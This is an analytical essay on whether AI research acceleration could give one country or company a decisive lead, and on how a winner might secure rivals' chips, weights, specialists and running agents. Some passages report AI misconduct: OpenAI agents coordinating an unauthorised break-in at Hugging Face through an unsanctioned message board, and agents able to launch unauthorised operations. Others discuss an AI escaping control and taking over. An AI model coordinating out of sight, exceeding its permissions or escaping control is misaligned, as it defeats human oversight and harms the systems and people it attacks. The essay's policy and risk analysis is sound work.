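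### How a lead of months could grow

The argument starts with AI doing AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, uses estimates by Eth and Davidson, who found that recent software improvements have helped AI as much as doubling the available computing power every six months would have. They thought software might improve three to six times faster if AI took over the research.

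Suppose two developers are six months apart, and each one's research speeds up fourfold once its AI reaches a certain level, so that its software doubles in effectiveness every month and a half. The leader goes through four doublings in the six months before the second developer reaches that level, which puts it 16 times ahead. Once the second developer speeds up too, the leader stays 16 times ahead in effectiveness and six months ahead in time. The gap keeps growing only if the leader's research keeps accelerating or the leader uses its six months to stop the other from catching up.

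To be decisive, a lead in AI would also have to produce another kind of power. The AI might design weapons, break into an enemy's computers, or make its owner so rich that nobody else could compete.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma models the economic route with two economies, a leader and a follower. They differ mainly in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. In the model, AI can do any work a person can and reliably does what its owners want. Neither side makes alliances or goes to war.

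The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. Imitation then tends to close the gaps. But using AI widely also produces experience that improves it, and people use better AI more widely. When hardware is plentiful and rivals can copy the leader's technology, the lead still grows if

βρ > λ₁λ₂

β is how strongly use improves quality, and ρ is how strongly quality increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would change without these two effects, and both are negative when imitation is closing the gaps. If each gap would shrink at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, so the lead would grow. If λ₁ is positive, AI progress speeds up further progress, and the lead grows however quickly the gap in use would otherwise close.

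Scarce hardware can also help the leader. It slows the leader at first, but a richer economy can afford more chips and data centres, and so use more AI and grow richer still.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In between 39% and 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Those cases took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of them.

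The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. λ₁ could take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability, so AI progress was self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs by assumption. The upper limit also depends on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation. Sytsma does not offer the results as forecasts. They are more useful for identifying the most important factor, how much of a leader's acceleration its rivals can copy.

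Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower obstructs the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slows its research. Under "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of extreme cases that each policy prevented.

| Follower's policy | AI progress feeds on itself | Other causes |
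|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the first column shows a follower in serious trouble. Strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it starts early, and much less often if it starts later. A government that believed it was in this position would have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described, and perhaps several years to act on it. The model does not include preventive war as an option.

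### Doubts about dominance

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for a lead to last. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but rivals knew the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic, another leading American AI company, says three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

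Arbel and Tokson concede that a few makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades, because rivals can't learn to build a factory from a published paper. AI runs on those chips, so part of the American advantage may also last.

They also doubt that self-improving AI would pull far ahead of its competitors, because returns to research usually diminish and electricity and hardware would become the bottlenecks. In their view, unless the returns were exponential, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But in the six-month example, the follower improves just as fast once it starts and is still 16 times behind. Whether that gap matters depends on what the leader can do with it.

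The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that neither the United States nor China would become dominant simply by building AGI. The country would also have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. CNAS considers five ways that AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control, at least, could easily leave the first country to build AGI worse off. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds it first, and Beijing has presumably considered doing the same if the United States does.

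Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to dominance. Iraq had none in 1991, so Aschenbrenner's comparison is much less useful for China or Russia. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so an AI could not easily disrupt them through a cyberattack. A surprise attack that destroyed 99% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would still leave six. Aschenbrenner argued that superhuman AI could develop sensors to find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and drones to disable them. Even if it could, the leading country would have to build and deploy these systems without alarming the other side, and then trust them to work the first time.

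The alarm itself could be disastrous, because a country expecting to lose its deterrent might strike first, as Arbel and Tokson warn. The political scientist Sarah Kreps is more hopeful. She argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. Either way, the claim that AI could make one country far richer than the rest is more plausible than the claim that it could let that country dictate terms to a nuclear power.

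### Where the lead stands in December 2026

Nobody has a decisive lead yet. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading American companies have also built stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap could be wider.

The pace of AI development has changed more clearly than the gap. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had staff working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed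 that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. AI therefore seems to be speeding up AI research, which is the first step in the argument for a decisive lead, though the size of the speedup is uncertain.

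The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That counts against Arbel and Tokson's expectation, at least for now. His "naive extrapolation" is that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, but a trend measured over one year at one company is weak evidence for that.

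At twice the old pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a year's lead did before. But rivals may be speeding up too, and METR's assessment doesn't show by how much, because it covers only Anthropic. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge that its competitors lack and could quickly use.

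A decisive lead might also be hard to recognise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Everyone could see that the Soviet Union had gone when its flag came down in December 1991, but a government overtaken in AI might learn of it late, or wrongly believe it had been overtaken.

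### "An eternal 1991"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI could do, brought the end of the Cold War into this debate as something to aim for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published it in October 2024. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even if temporary. The coalition would secure its own chip supply, delay its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing.

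If all this worked, Amodei wrote, it "could optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'", with democracies dominant and Fukuyama's hopes fulfilled. But earlier in the same section he noted that liberal democracy had not finally triumphed, and that trade had failed to make China liberal. He wanted to make the 1991 balance of power permanent. He did not discuss what else came with it, such as the unguarded uranium, the ruined economy and the promises that each side understood differently.

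The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests. His main reason was that nobody knew how to control AGI, so no human would win a race to build it.

Amodei returned to the subject in 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, which begins with the dangers. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing as a new country. His first worry is what goals this AI "country" would have. Another is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" might control it and use it to dominate the world. In 2024 he had mainly discussed how democracies could get ahead of autocracies. The later essay gives more reason to ask who within a democracy would hold the power, and whether any human would.

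*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by RAND researchers Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures, chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood. One of them, "The New '90s", draws on the comparison with the 1990s. In this scenario, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the US government. AI turns out to be better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes direct control of its development. Foreign rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. Washington can therefore decide who gets access and how to distribute the benefits.

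The scenario depends on a good deal going right:

- the AI is safe and does what it should
- export controls work and nobody steals the models
- the United States needs little from other countries to stay ahead
- the government keeps its legitimacy through the social disruption
- adversaries are too weak to challenge the result

Pavel and colleagues say little about what could go wrong, but the scenario could fail if any of these conditions is not met. They admit that the historical analogies are weaker here than for their other scenarios, and mention Britain's lead in the industrial revolution as an alternative analogy. The last condition is the least like the 1990s. Russia was weak then because its state and economy had collapsed, but a China that had fallen a year behind in AI would still have its factories, army and nuclear weapons.

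### What the winner does next

The pseudonymous American writer Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks supporters of a race with China what they would do after winning it. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China, or two at most. The Chinese government sees that it can be done, declares an emergency and starts to catch up. Gwern wants to know what the Americans would do with their year, and lists the obvious options:

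- sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking them
- persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China
- share or license the technology to buy China off
- do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth

Sabotage and air strikes could start a war between nuclear powers, and China could veto any approval by the Security Council. The government would also lose its lead if it shared the AGI, or eventually if it did nothing. Gwern adds that asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan if it can only suggest things the government is unwilling to do. Gwern also asks who would decide how to use the victory, since it may not be the people who want to win the race.

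Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once it was clear that Germany had no serious rival project. Stimson did face it in September 1945, when he suggested a direct approach to Moscow, but by then the United States had already used the atomic bomb. The United States kept its monopoly for four years and never found a lasting use for it.

The challenge is hardest to answer if the lead is short and rivals can copy it. In the simulations where AI progress feeds on itself, the winner could do nothing and still pull further ahead. But Sytsma says this economic advantage does not let its holder compel others by force. The follower would also have years to decide whether to accept the winner's advantage.

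Amodei wants to use the lead to strike a bargain with rivals while it lasts, and Aschenbrenner also wanted to offer them a share of the benefits. Such an offer has to persuade a rival that it will still get its share after it stops competing. Arbel and Tokson reject the premise, arguing that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that the United States should do none of these. They would rather aim for AI that is safer and more useful than China's. That policy is sensible if leads are always short, but it would help little if one turned out to be long.

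Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, propose a goal that people on different sides might share. It includes a global security architecture that keeps relations among competing powers stable enough for them to build something better. This is probably the right goal, and it resembles what the peacemakers of 1815 achieved after defeating Napoleon. But Gwern is asking how to reach it from a one-year lead over a rival that has not been defeated.

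### Four kinds of winner

In most of this debate, the winner is a country. It could also be a coalition, a company, or an AI system that its makers do not control, and the aftermath would be different in each case.

If a state gains the decisive lead, it is the kind of winner Ikenberry's theory describes. It can sign treaties, join institutions and offer to defend others, and if it is a democracy, foreigners can watch it debate whether to keep its commitments. The main danger, as throughout the 1990s, is that a promise made by one government depends on the next one to keep it. The losing states would also still exist and would still have their weapons and grievances.

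A coalition may be easier for outsiders to trust, because its members can restrain one another. But they can also quarrel, as the allies of 1815 did over Poland and Saxony. An AI coalition would also be unequal, because one member, almost certainly the United States, would own most of the data centres. Its partners would need protection from it nearly as much as the losers would, and Schweller's objection that institutions cannot bind a strong state would apply to those partners first.

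If a company gained the lead, the first contest would probably be with its own government. An AI company has no army and cannot sign a treaty, and a government can tax it, regulate it or seize its computers. In "The New '90s" the government takes control early, so the problem does not arise. If the government acted late, it might already depend on the company's AI for its own defence. A company's promises can be more reliable than a state's because courts can enforce a contract, but only while the courts are stronger than the company. The nearest precedent, the British East India Company, is discouraging. It ruled much of India with its own army for about a century, until the British government took over in 1858 after a major rebellion.

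The fourth possibility is that an AI system escapes human control and gains a decisive lead. The country that built it would then be among the losers, and there would be nobody to negotiate a settlement. People would have no obvious way to punish the AI for breaking a promise, and no experience of how it would use power. Amodei thinks an AI "country" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably choose to, but considers the risk real because training produces behaviour that developers neither intend nor fully understand.

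METR has been looking for signs of this. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In November METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research, and agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. That judgement covers only those models, and any AI that could give someone a decisive lead would have to be far more capable.

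## After a decisive AI lead: dangerous systems left in many hands

If one state or company pulled decisively ahead in AI, everyone else's systems would still exist, and falling behind would not make them safer. A model a year behind the leader's might still help a terrorist design a pathogen or a criminal break into a power grid. The losers would have model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), chips, data centres and skilled staff. Some of their models would already be available for anyone to download, and some of their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) would still be running.

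The winner would want to keep dangerous systems from thieves and terrorists, and most rival governments would want that too. It might also want to stop its rivals from catching up, which they would resist. Nunn-Lugar mostly served aims that both sides shared. Russia accepted American help guarding uranium because it also had reason to fear theft, and it scrapped missiles under a treaty that cut American ones as well.

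Few proposals for governing AI mention Nunn-Lugar. One that does is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The paper cites the Moscow science centre, which it traces to Nunn-Lugar, as a precedent for keeping specialists in peaceful jobs. The comparisons below with the programme's other tools, such as removing, buying and guarding dangerous material, are inferences from its record rather than published proposals.

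### Uranium, chips and weights

The table compares what a winner could do about each of these assets with what governments did about highly enriched uranium in the 1990s.

| Asset | Count it | Guard it | Buy it | Destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Yes, by weight, with some error | Yes | Yes | Yes, by diluting it |
| Chips and data centres | Large clusters yes, small ones hardly | Yes | Yes, but the seller can get more | Yes |
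| Unreleased weights | Not the copies | Until the first theft | Only a copy | Nobody can prove the last copy is gone |
| Specialists | Roughly | Only by keeping track of them | By hiring them | No |
| Released weights | The models, not the copies | No | No | No |
| Running agents | If they stay on known computers | By monitoring them | No | By shutting down every copy |

Chips are the most like uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, come from a few suppliers and exist in countable units. But uranium is radioactive, so a detector at a border has some chance of finding it, while a smuggled chip gives off no radiation. Uranium also stays useful for longer. The material stolen in the 1990s would still work in a bomb today, but a chip falls behind newer ones within a few years. A hidden stock of chips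 should therefore matter less each year if its owner can't buy more, although better software partly makes up for old hardware.

Weights are hard to make, as uranium is, but they are much easier to copy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once someone has invented them, which is much less true of nuclear weapons. When Leonid Smirnov stole uranium from the institute at Podolsk, better bookkeeping could have revealed the loss. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Recovering the file doesn't help either, because the thief may have another copy. For the same reason, an operation like Project Sapphire would not work for weights. American aircraft ended the danger in Kazakhstan by flying the uranium out, but a rival that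 handed over its weights could keep a duplicate.

The size of a model's file offers some protection. The largest models take up terabytes, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that this may make copying them somewhat easier to notice. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed. A limit on outgoing data could therefore serve the same purpose as a radiation detector at the gate, which Podolsk lacked. The limit would be awkward for a data centre that also sends answers to millions of customers.

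A thief also needs chips to run the model. A one-terabyte model would just about fit on sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and cost about $500,000 in 2025. A criminal gang could afford that. But a government that wanted a million copies to do its research would need huge data centres. Controlling chips can therefore slow a rival state that has stolen a model, but it will hardly stop a small group from using one.

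### How well companies guard their weights

In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels for AI developers. The first is meant to stop amateurs, the third to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth, SL5, to protect developers that a powerful state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines SL5 as security that could plausibly defeat the most important operations of the world's most capable cyber powers.

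No leading company is thought to be close to that. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level three. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most were between levels two and three, and noted that companies do not disclose their levels. IAPS's *After Mythos* finds that most leading companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. These are outsiders' estimates, but Anthropic does not seem to disagree. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about its revised safety policy of February 2026, explains that the original policy promised stricter safeguards, including against theft of weights, as models became more capable. It also cites RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies.

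The known intrusions are less alarming than the ratings. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day of the model's limited release. The group could use the model without having its weights, and neither incident shows that anyone stole weights. But the lack of a known theft is even weaker evidence here than it was for Russian warheads, because a stolen warhead would be missing, while a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place.

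The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that more than 50 people from AI companies, government, data centres and chip suppliers are working on a way to reach the top security level. The group wants to make companies more likely to be secure against states by 2028, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of its director. If somebody gained a decisive lead before then, the winner would have to assume that foreign intelligence services might already have copies of the losers' model weights, and possibly of the winner's own.

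The winner might be able to pay for better security around rivals' AI systems, as the United States did at Russian institutes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that adversaries can share technology that makes AI safer, much as Americans and Soviets shared expertise on restricting access to nuclear weapons. Publishing a security standard would be the easiest way, because a rival could apply it without letting foreigners in. A rival would be much less likely to install American security software to protect its most valuable secret.

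However, the winner might not want its rivals' security to be very good. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it. This only works if developers' security keeps out terrorists but still lets rival governments see in and interfere. A winner that helped a rival reach level five would be shutting out its own spies. The United States gave up nothing similar when it helped fence off Russian uranium, because it was not relying on being able to break in.

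### Counting and buying chips

Physical chips are easier to protect than model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that current data centre security may already be enough to prevent chip theft, if countries cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes an unprecedented concentration of value in these buildings. This concentration makes them attractive targets, but also leaves fewer places to guard than if the chips were scattered.

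Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think it may be quite difficult to find those with fewer than 100. They propose registering every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 within ten days and above 100 within a hundred days. Registering clusters down to 16 chips would take two years. Inspectors would visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had turned them into data centres.

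Clusters that agencies might miss could still train capable models. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could in about five weeks do the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. The owner of such a cluster would not overtake a winner with millions of newer chips, but could train a more capable model each year as training methods improved.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have already moved into China. Scher and colleagues put the number of H100s between 100,000 and 1 million, a far wider range than estimates of the Soviet warhead stockpile. They suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who keep using them in monitored buildings. Governments would also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them.

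Buying all those smuggled H100s at 2025 prices would cost between $3 billion and $31 billion. Russia earned about $17 billion from its warhead uranium, so the price is not outlandish. But Russia had stopped making uranium for weapons, so every tonne it sold left it with less. A country that still makes chips could sell its old ones and spend the money on replacements. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Huawei will probably produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. That equals roughly 70,000 to 140,000 of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips, enough to replace 100,000 H100s within about a year. Buying chips would therefore work only if someone also monitored the factories.

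Chips that report their location would reduce the need for inspectors. The Chip Security Act, a US bill promoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, would require companies to verify where their chips are, with on-site audits if necessary. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that controls able to resist a government working in secret would take another two to five years to develop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is getting countries to adopt such chips, and proposes subsidising them for hospitals, schools and farm services. Poorer countries might accept that, but a rival power would fear that foreigners who receive reports from its chips could also switch them off.

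### Jobs for specialists

Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Probably only a few hundred people are critical to building the best models. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for such a model. These numbers are close to the CIA's estimate of 2,000 Soviet experts on nuclear weapon design, so keeping track of most of the AI staff seems feasible.

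Keeping rivals' AI researchers employed would cost much more than supporting weapons scientists did in Russia. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about three times what the Moscow centre distributed in total over its two decades there. The winner could also recruit them, as the United States did with German rocket engineers after 1945. In 1992 Congress set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists with skills in weapons and other high technology. But Soviet specialists were easier for foreign governments to recruit because their institutes had stopped paying them, while a rival government that wanted to catch up would pay its AI researchers well and might not let them leave.

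A jobs programme may also come too late. The usual argument for expecting a decisive lead is that AI will take over AI research. If it does, a stolen model will provide much of the expertise, and whoever has enough chips to run it will need fewer human experts. A bomb-maker in 1992, by contrast, needed both uranium and someone who knew how to use it. Grants to specialists would therefore do the most good before AI can replace them, which is also before anyone has a decisive lead.

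### Released models and running agents

Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more computing power than Scher and colleagues' draft would allow, and many had been released openly. The draft would prohibit large-scale retraining of these models but not their continued use. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies' public ones, so whoever gained a decisive lead would find fairly recent AI already on computers everywhere.

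Once dangerous AI models are in many hands, governments should protect what attackers would need or target instead of trying to take custody of the models. Nunn-Lugar's later work outside Russia, which helped countries protect laboratories that handle dangerous germs, is the more useful precedent. A terrorist with a helpful AI model still needs materials and equipment, and governments can guard those. They can also repair software flaws before somebody's AI finds them. A dangerous model can be kept out of circulation only before its release, when the developer's own government is best placed to object.

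The Soviet arsenal had no close equivalent to AI agents that are already running, since a warhead does not act on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to coordinate a break-in lasting several days at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was a well-funded leading company, and nobody yet had a decisive lead.

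METR's exercise at four AI companies earlier that year gives more reason to think people could stop such agents. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down with a determined effort. Shutting them down still depends on someone making that effort. Some Russian guards left their posts when their pay stopped, and an AI company that had lost its customers might well cut the staff who monitor its agents.

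### A rival that can refuse

A failing company is the closest AI parallel to the Soviet collapse. Its best staff would leave, its security budget would shrink, and its creditors could try to sell the weights to the highest bidder. Its managers might welcome help, as Soviet officials did in 1991, but its government could also act without their consent. Scher and colleagues note that the US constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays for it. A fund to take over the weights, chips and running agents of failing developers would resemble Nunn-Lugar more than any treaty with China would, and it would not need a foreign government's permission.

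A rival state would be in a much stronger position than Russia was in the 1990s. It would still have its army and tax revenue, and China would still have its nuclear weapons. Russia accepted American help because it was short of money, but China could pay its own guards.

Forcing a rival to give up its AI would be dangerous and might not work. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against countries that break the rules. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into negotiating away its programme have not succeeded so far. A rival with nuclear weapons could also retaliate with them, which Iran could not do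 because it had none.

Access to better chips might persuade some countries to accept safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries that accept safeguards and track their chips could buy large numbers of the most advanced ones. China could benefit from this while its own production is so small, but it would be relying on a supplier that could cut it off once its own chip industry had declined.

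A disaster caused by agents or thieves could do more, because it might frighten a rival into wanting help for the same reason the winner wanted to give it. It is less certain that the winner would offer any. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises in which participants advised an American president who had learned of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, and then of an American company that claimed to have built it. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Officials who shared that second worry would probably treat a rival's unsecured model weights as an opportunity before they treated them as a common danger.

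The countries would have to inspect each other, as they did under START. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. China could therefore veto an inspection in China, just as Russia could veto Security Council action on Ukraine. To compensate, the draft relies on each country's spies and satellites and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

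The larger problem is that the draft was written for two powers that both stop. After a decisive lead, the winner would presumably keep its own AI, while the loser gave up chips it would need to defend itself or catch up. Ukraine made a similar choice in 1994, when it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it had far less bargaining power than the loser would have. McNamara recalls a Cold War idea that may help, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. Bush's withdrawal of American tactical weapons in September 1991 worked in much the same way. A winner could begin by opening some of its own data centres to inspectors. Older sites it no longer needed would be the easiest to open, but opening them would also impress a rival least.

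Some doubt that any such agreement would hold. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that China wants AI arms control because the United States would obey the rules and China would cheat, as Germany did after Versailles. It adds that China knows it is behind in several critical areas. The risk of cheating is a good reason to focus on chips and factories, which inspectors can see, and to put little trust in promises to delete weights. China's awareness that it is behind suggests that a trailing rival may have a real interest in limits, provided they bind the leader too.

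A rival that grants access in a crisis might later withdraw it. Russia let Americans into its nuclear sites when it was poor, and stopped once it could pay for the work itself. Russia took two decades to reach that point, but an AI rival might recover in only a year or two. If the winner worked at the pace of Nunn-Lugar's first year, when only two shipments of aid reached Russia, it would hardly have started by then.

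Much of the work of securing a rival's chips and model weights would depend on the rival's continuing consent, as the fences and inventories in Russia did, because the rival could replace the chips and might have kept copies of the weights. Scher and colleagues would require any country leaving their agreement to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. They admit this would be hard to enforce, given that North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One stronger measure they mention is placing important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. A great power might agree to that while it was frightened, but probably not a year later.

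## After a decisive AI lead: promises and shares for those who fell behind

A rival would be more willing to accept inspections or give up chips if it knew the limit on what the winner could take from it afterwards. In the four-period example of states A and B, B would keep the peace if A could take no more than 0.7 of the stake in each later period. B would then get a total of 1.9 and A would get 2.1. A penalty above 0.7 would deter A from breaking the limit.

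If A's lead is decisive, however, A is certain to win any war, and B has no threat left. A can then take the whole stake in the three later periods, worth 3 instead of 2.1, so the gain from cheating rises to 0.9. To prevent cheating, either someone other than B must impose a penalty larger than 0.9, or A must hand over B's later share in advance, in a form A can't take back.

### A coalition with temporary rules

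Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, deals with the extreme case in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in all but name. The project's board would decide what rules the AI follows. If the AI then improved fast enough, nobody outside could overrule the board. Forethought thinks this possibility makes several arrangements more desirable, though it holds these views weakly and leaves many other considerations aside:

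- governments run the project, not a company
- several democracies share control of it
- its rules are temporary, and the members must renegotiate them after a set number of years
- each member has a fixed share of the votes, with more for larger countries
- countries outside the project receive major benefits and credible reassurance that it will not violate their sovereignty later

The votes are fixed because advanced AI might let a country expand its population very quickly, for instance by adding digital citizens. If a company built AGI first, Forethought expects the company's home government to step in anyway, hastily and without foreign partners.

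For a while, partners could restrain the leading country better than outsiders could. Forethought points out that other countries could threaten to withhold essential chip-making components from a country that led alone. Members of a coalition would keep some of that leverage, but only until the leader's AI could design and build replacements.

Forethought's precedent for the temporary rules is Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. An interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member about 61% of the votes, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 ended the American majority. This is an example of a technological leader giving up control on schedule. But communications satellites could not be used to conquer other countries, and western European countries were starting to build their own. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped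 to found a rival network.

An expiry date can also hurt the weaker side. The agreement behind Nunn-Lugar lapsed in 2013 and New START in 2026, and neither had a full replacement. If temporary AI rules stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, a winner that liked them could refuse to negotiate. If the rules lapsed before then, no rules would bind the winner. So the interim agreement would have to state what happens if talks fail, for example that votes would then be allocated by a formula the members chose at the start.

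Outsiders would get much less. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries formal power over the project. It reasons that replacing a single ruler with a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a sensible way to think about the variety of views among those in charge, but it would not reassure China, which has nuclear weapons and would be among those left out. Russia was in a similar position after 1997, when it had a seat on a joint council with NATO but no veto.

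Outsiders would therefore depend on the assurances about sovereignty. Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum suggests that they should ask what counts as a violation, who decides whether one has happened, and what follows. These questions are harder to answer for interference using AI than for an invasion. An AI power could manipulate an election, read a government's messages or make a country's economy depend on its systems without sending soldiers. An assurance that covered only invasion would miss the most likely violations, and one that also covered these acts would need a way to prove who was responsible.

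### What the winner could share

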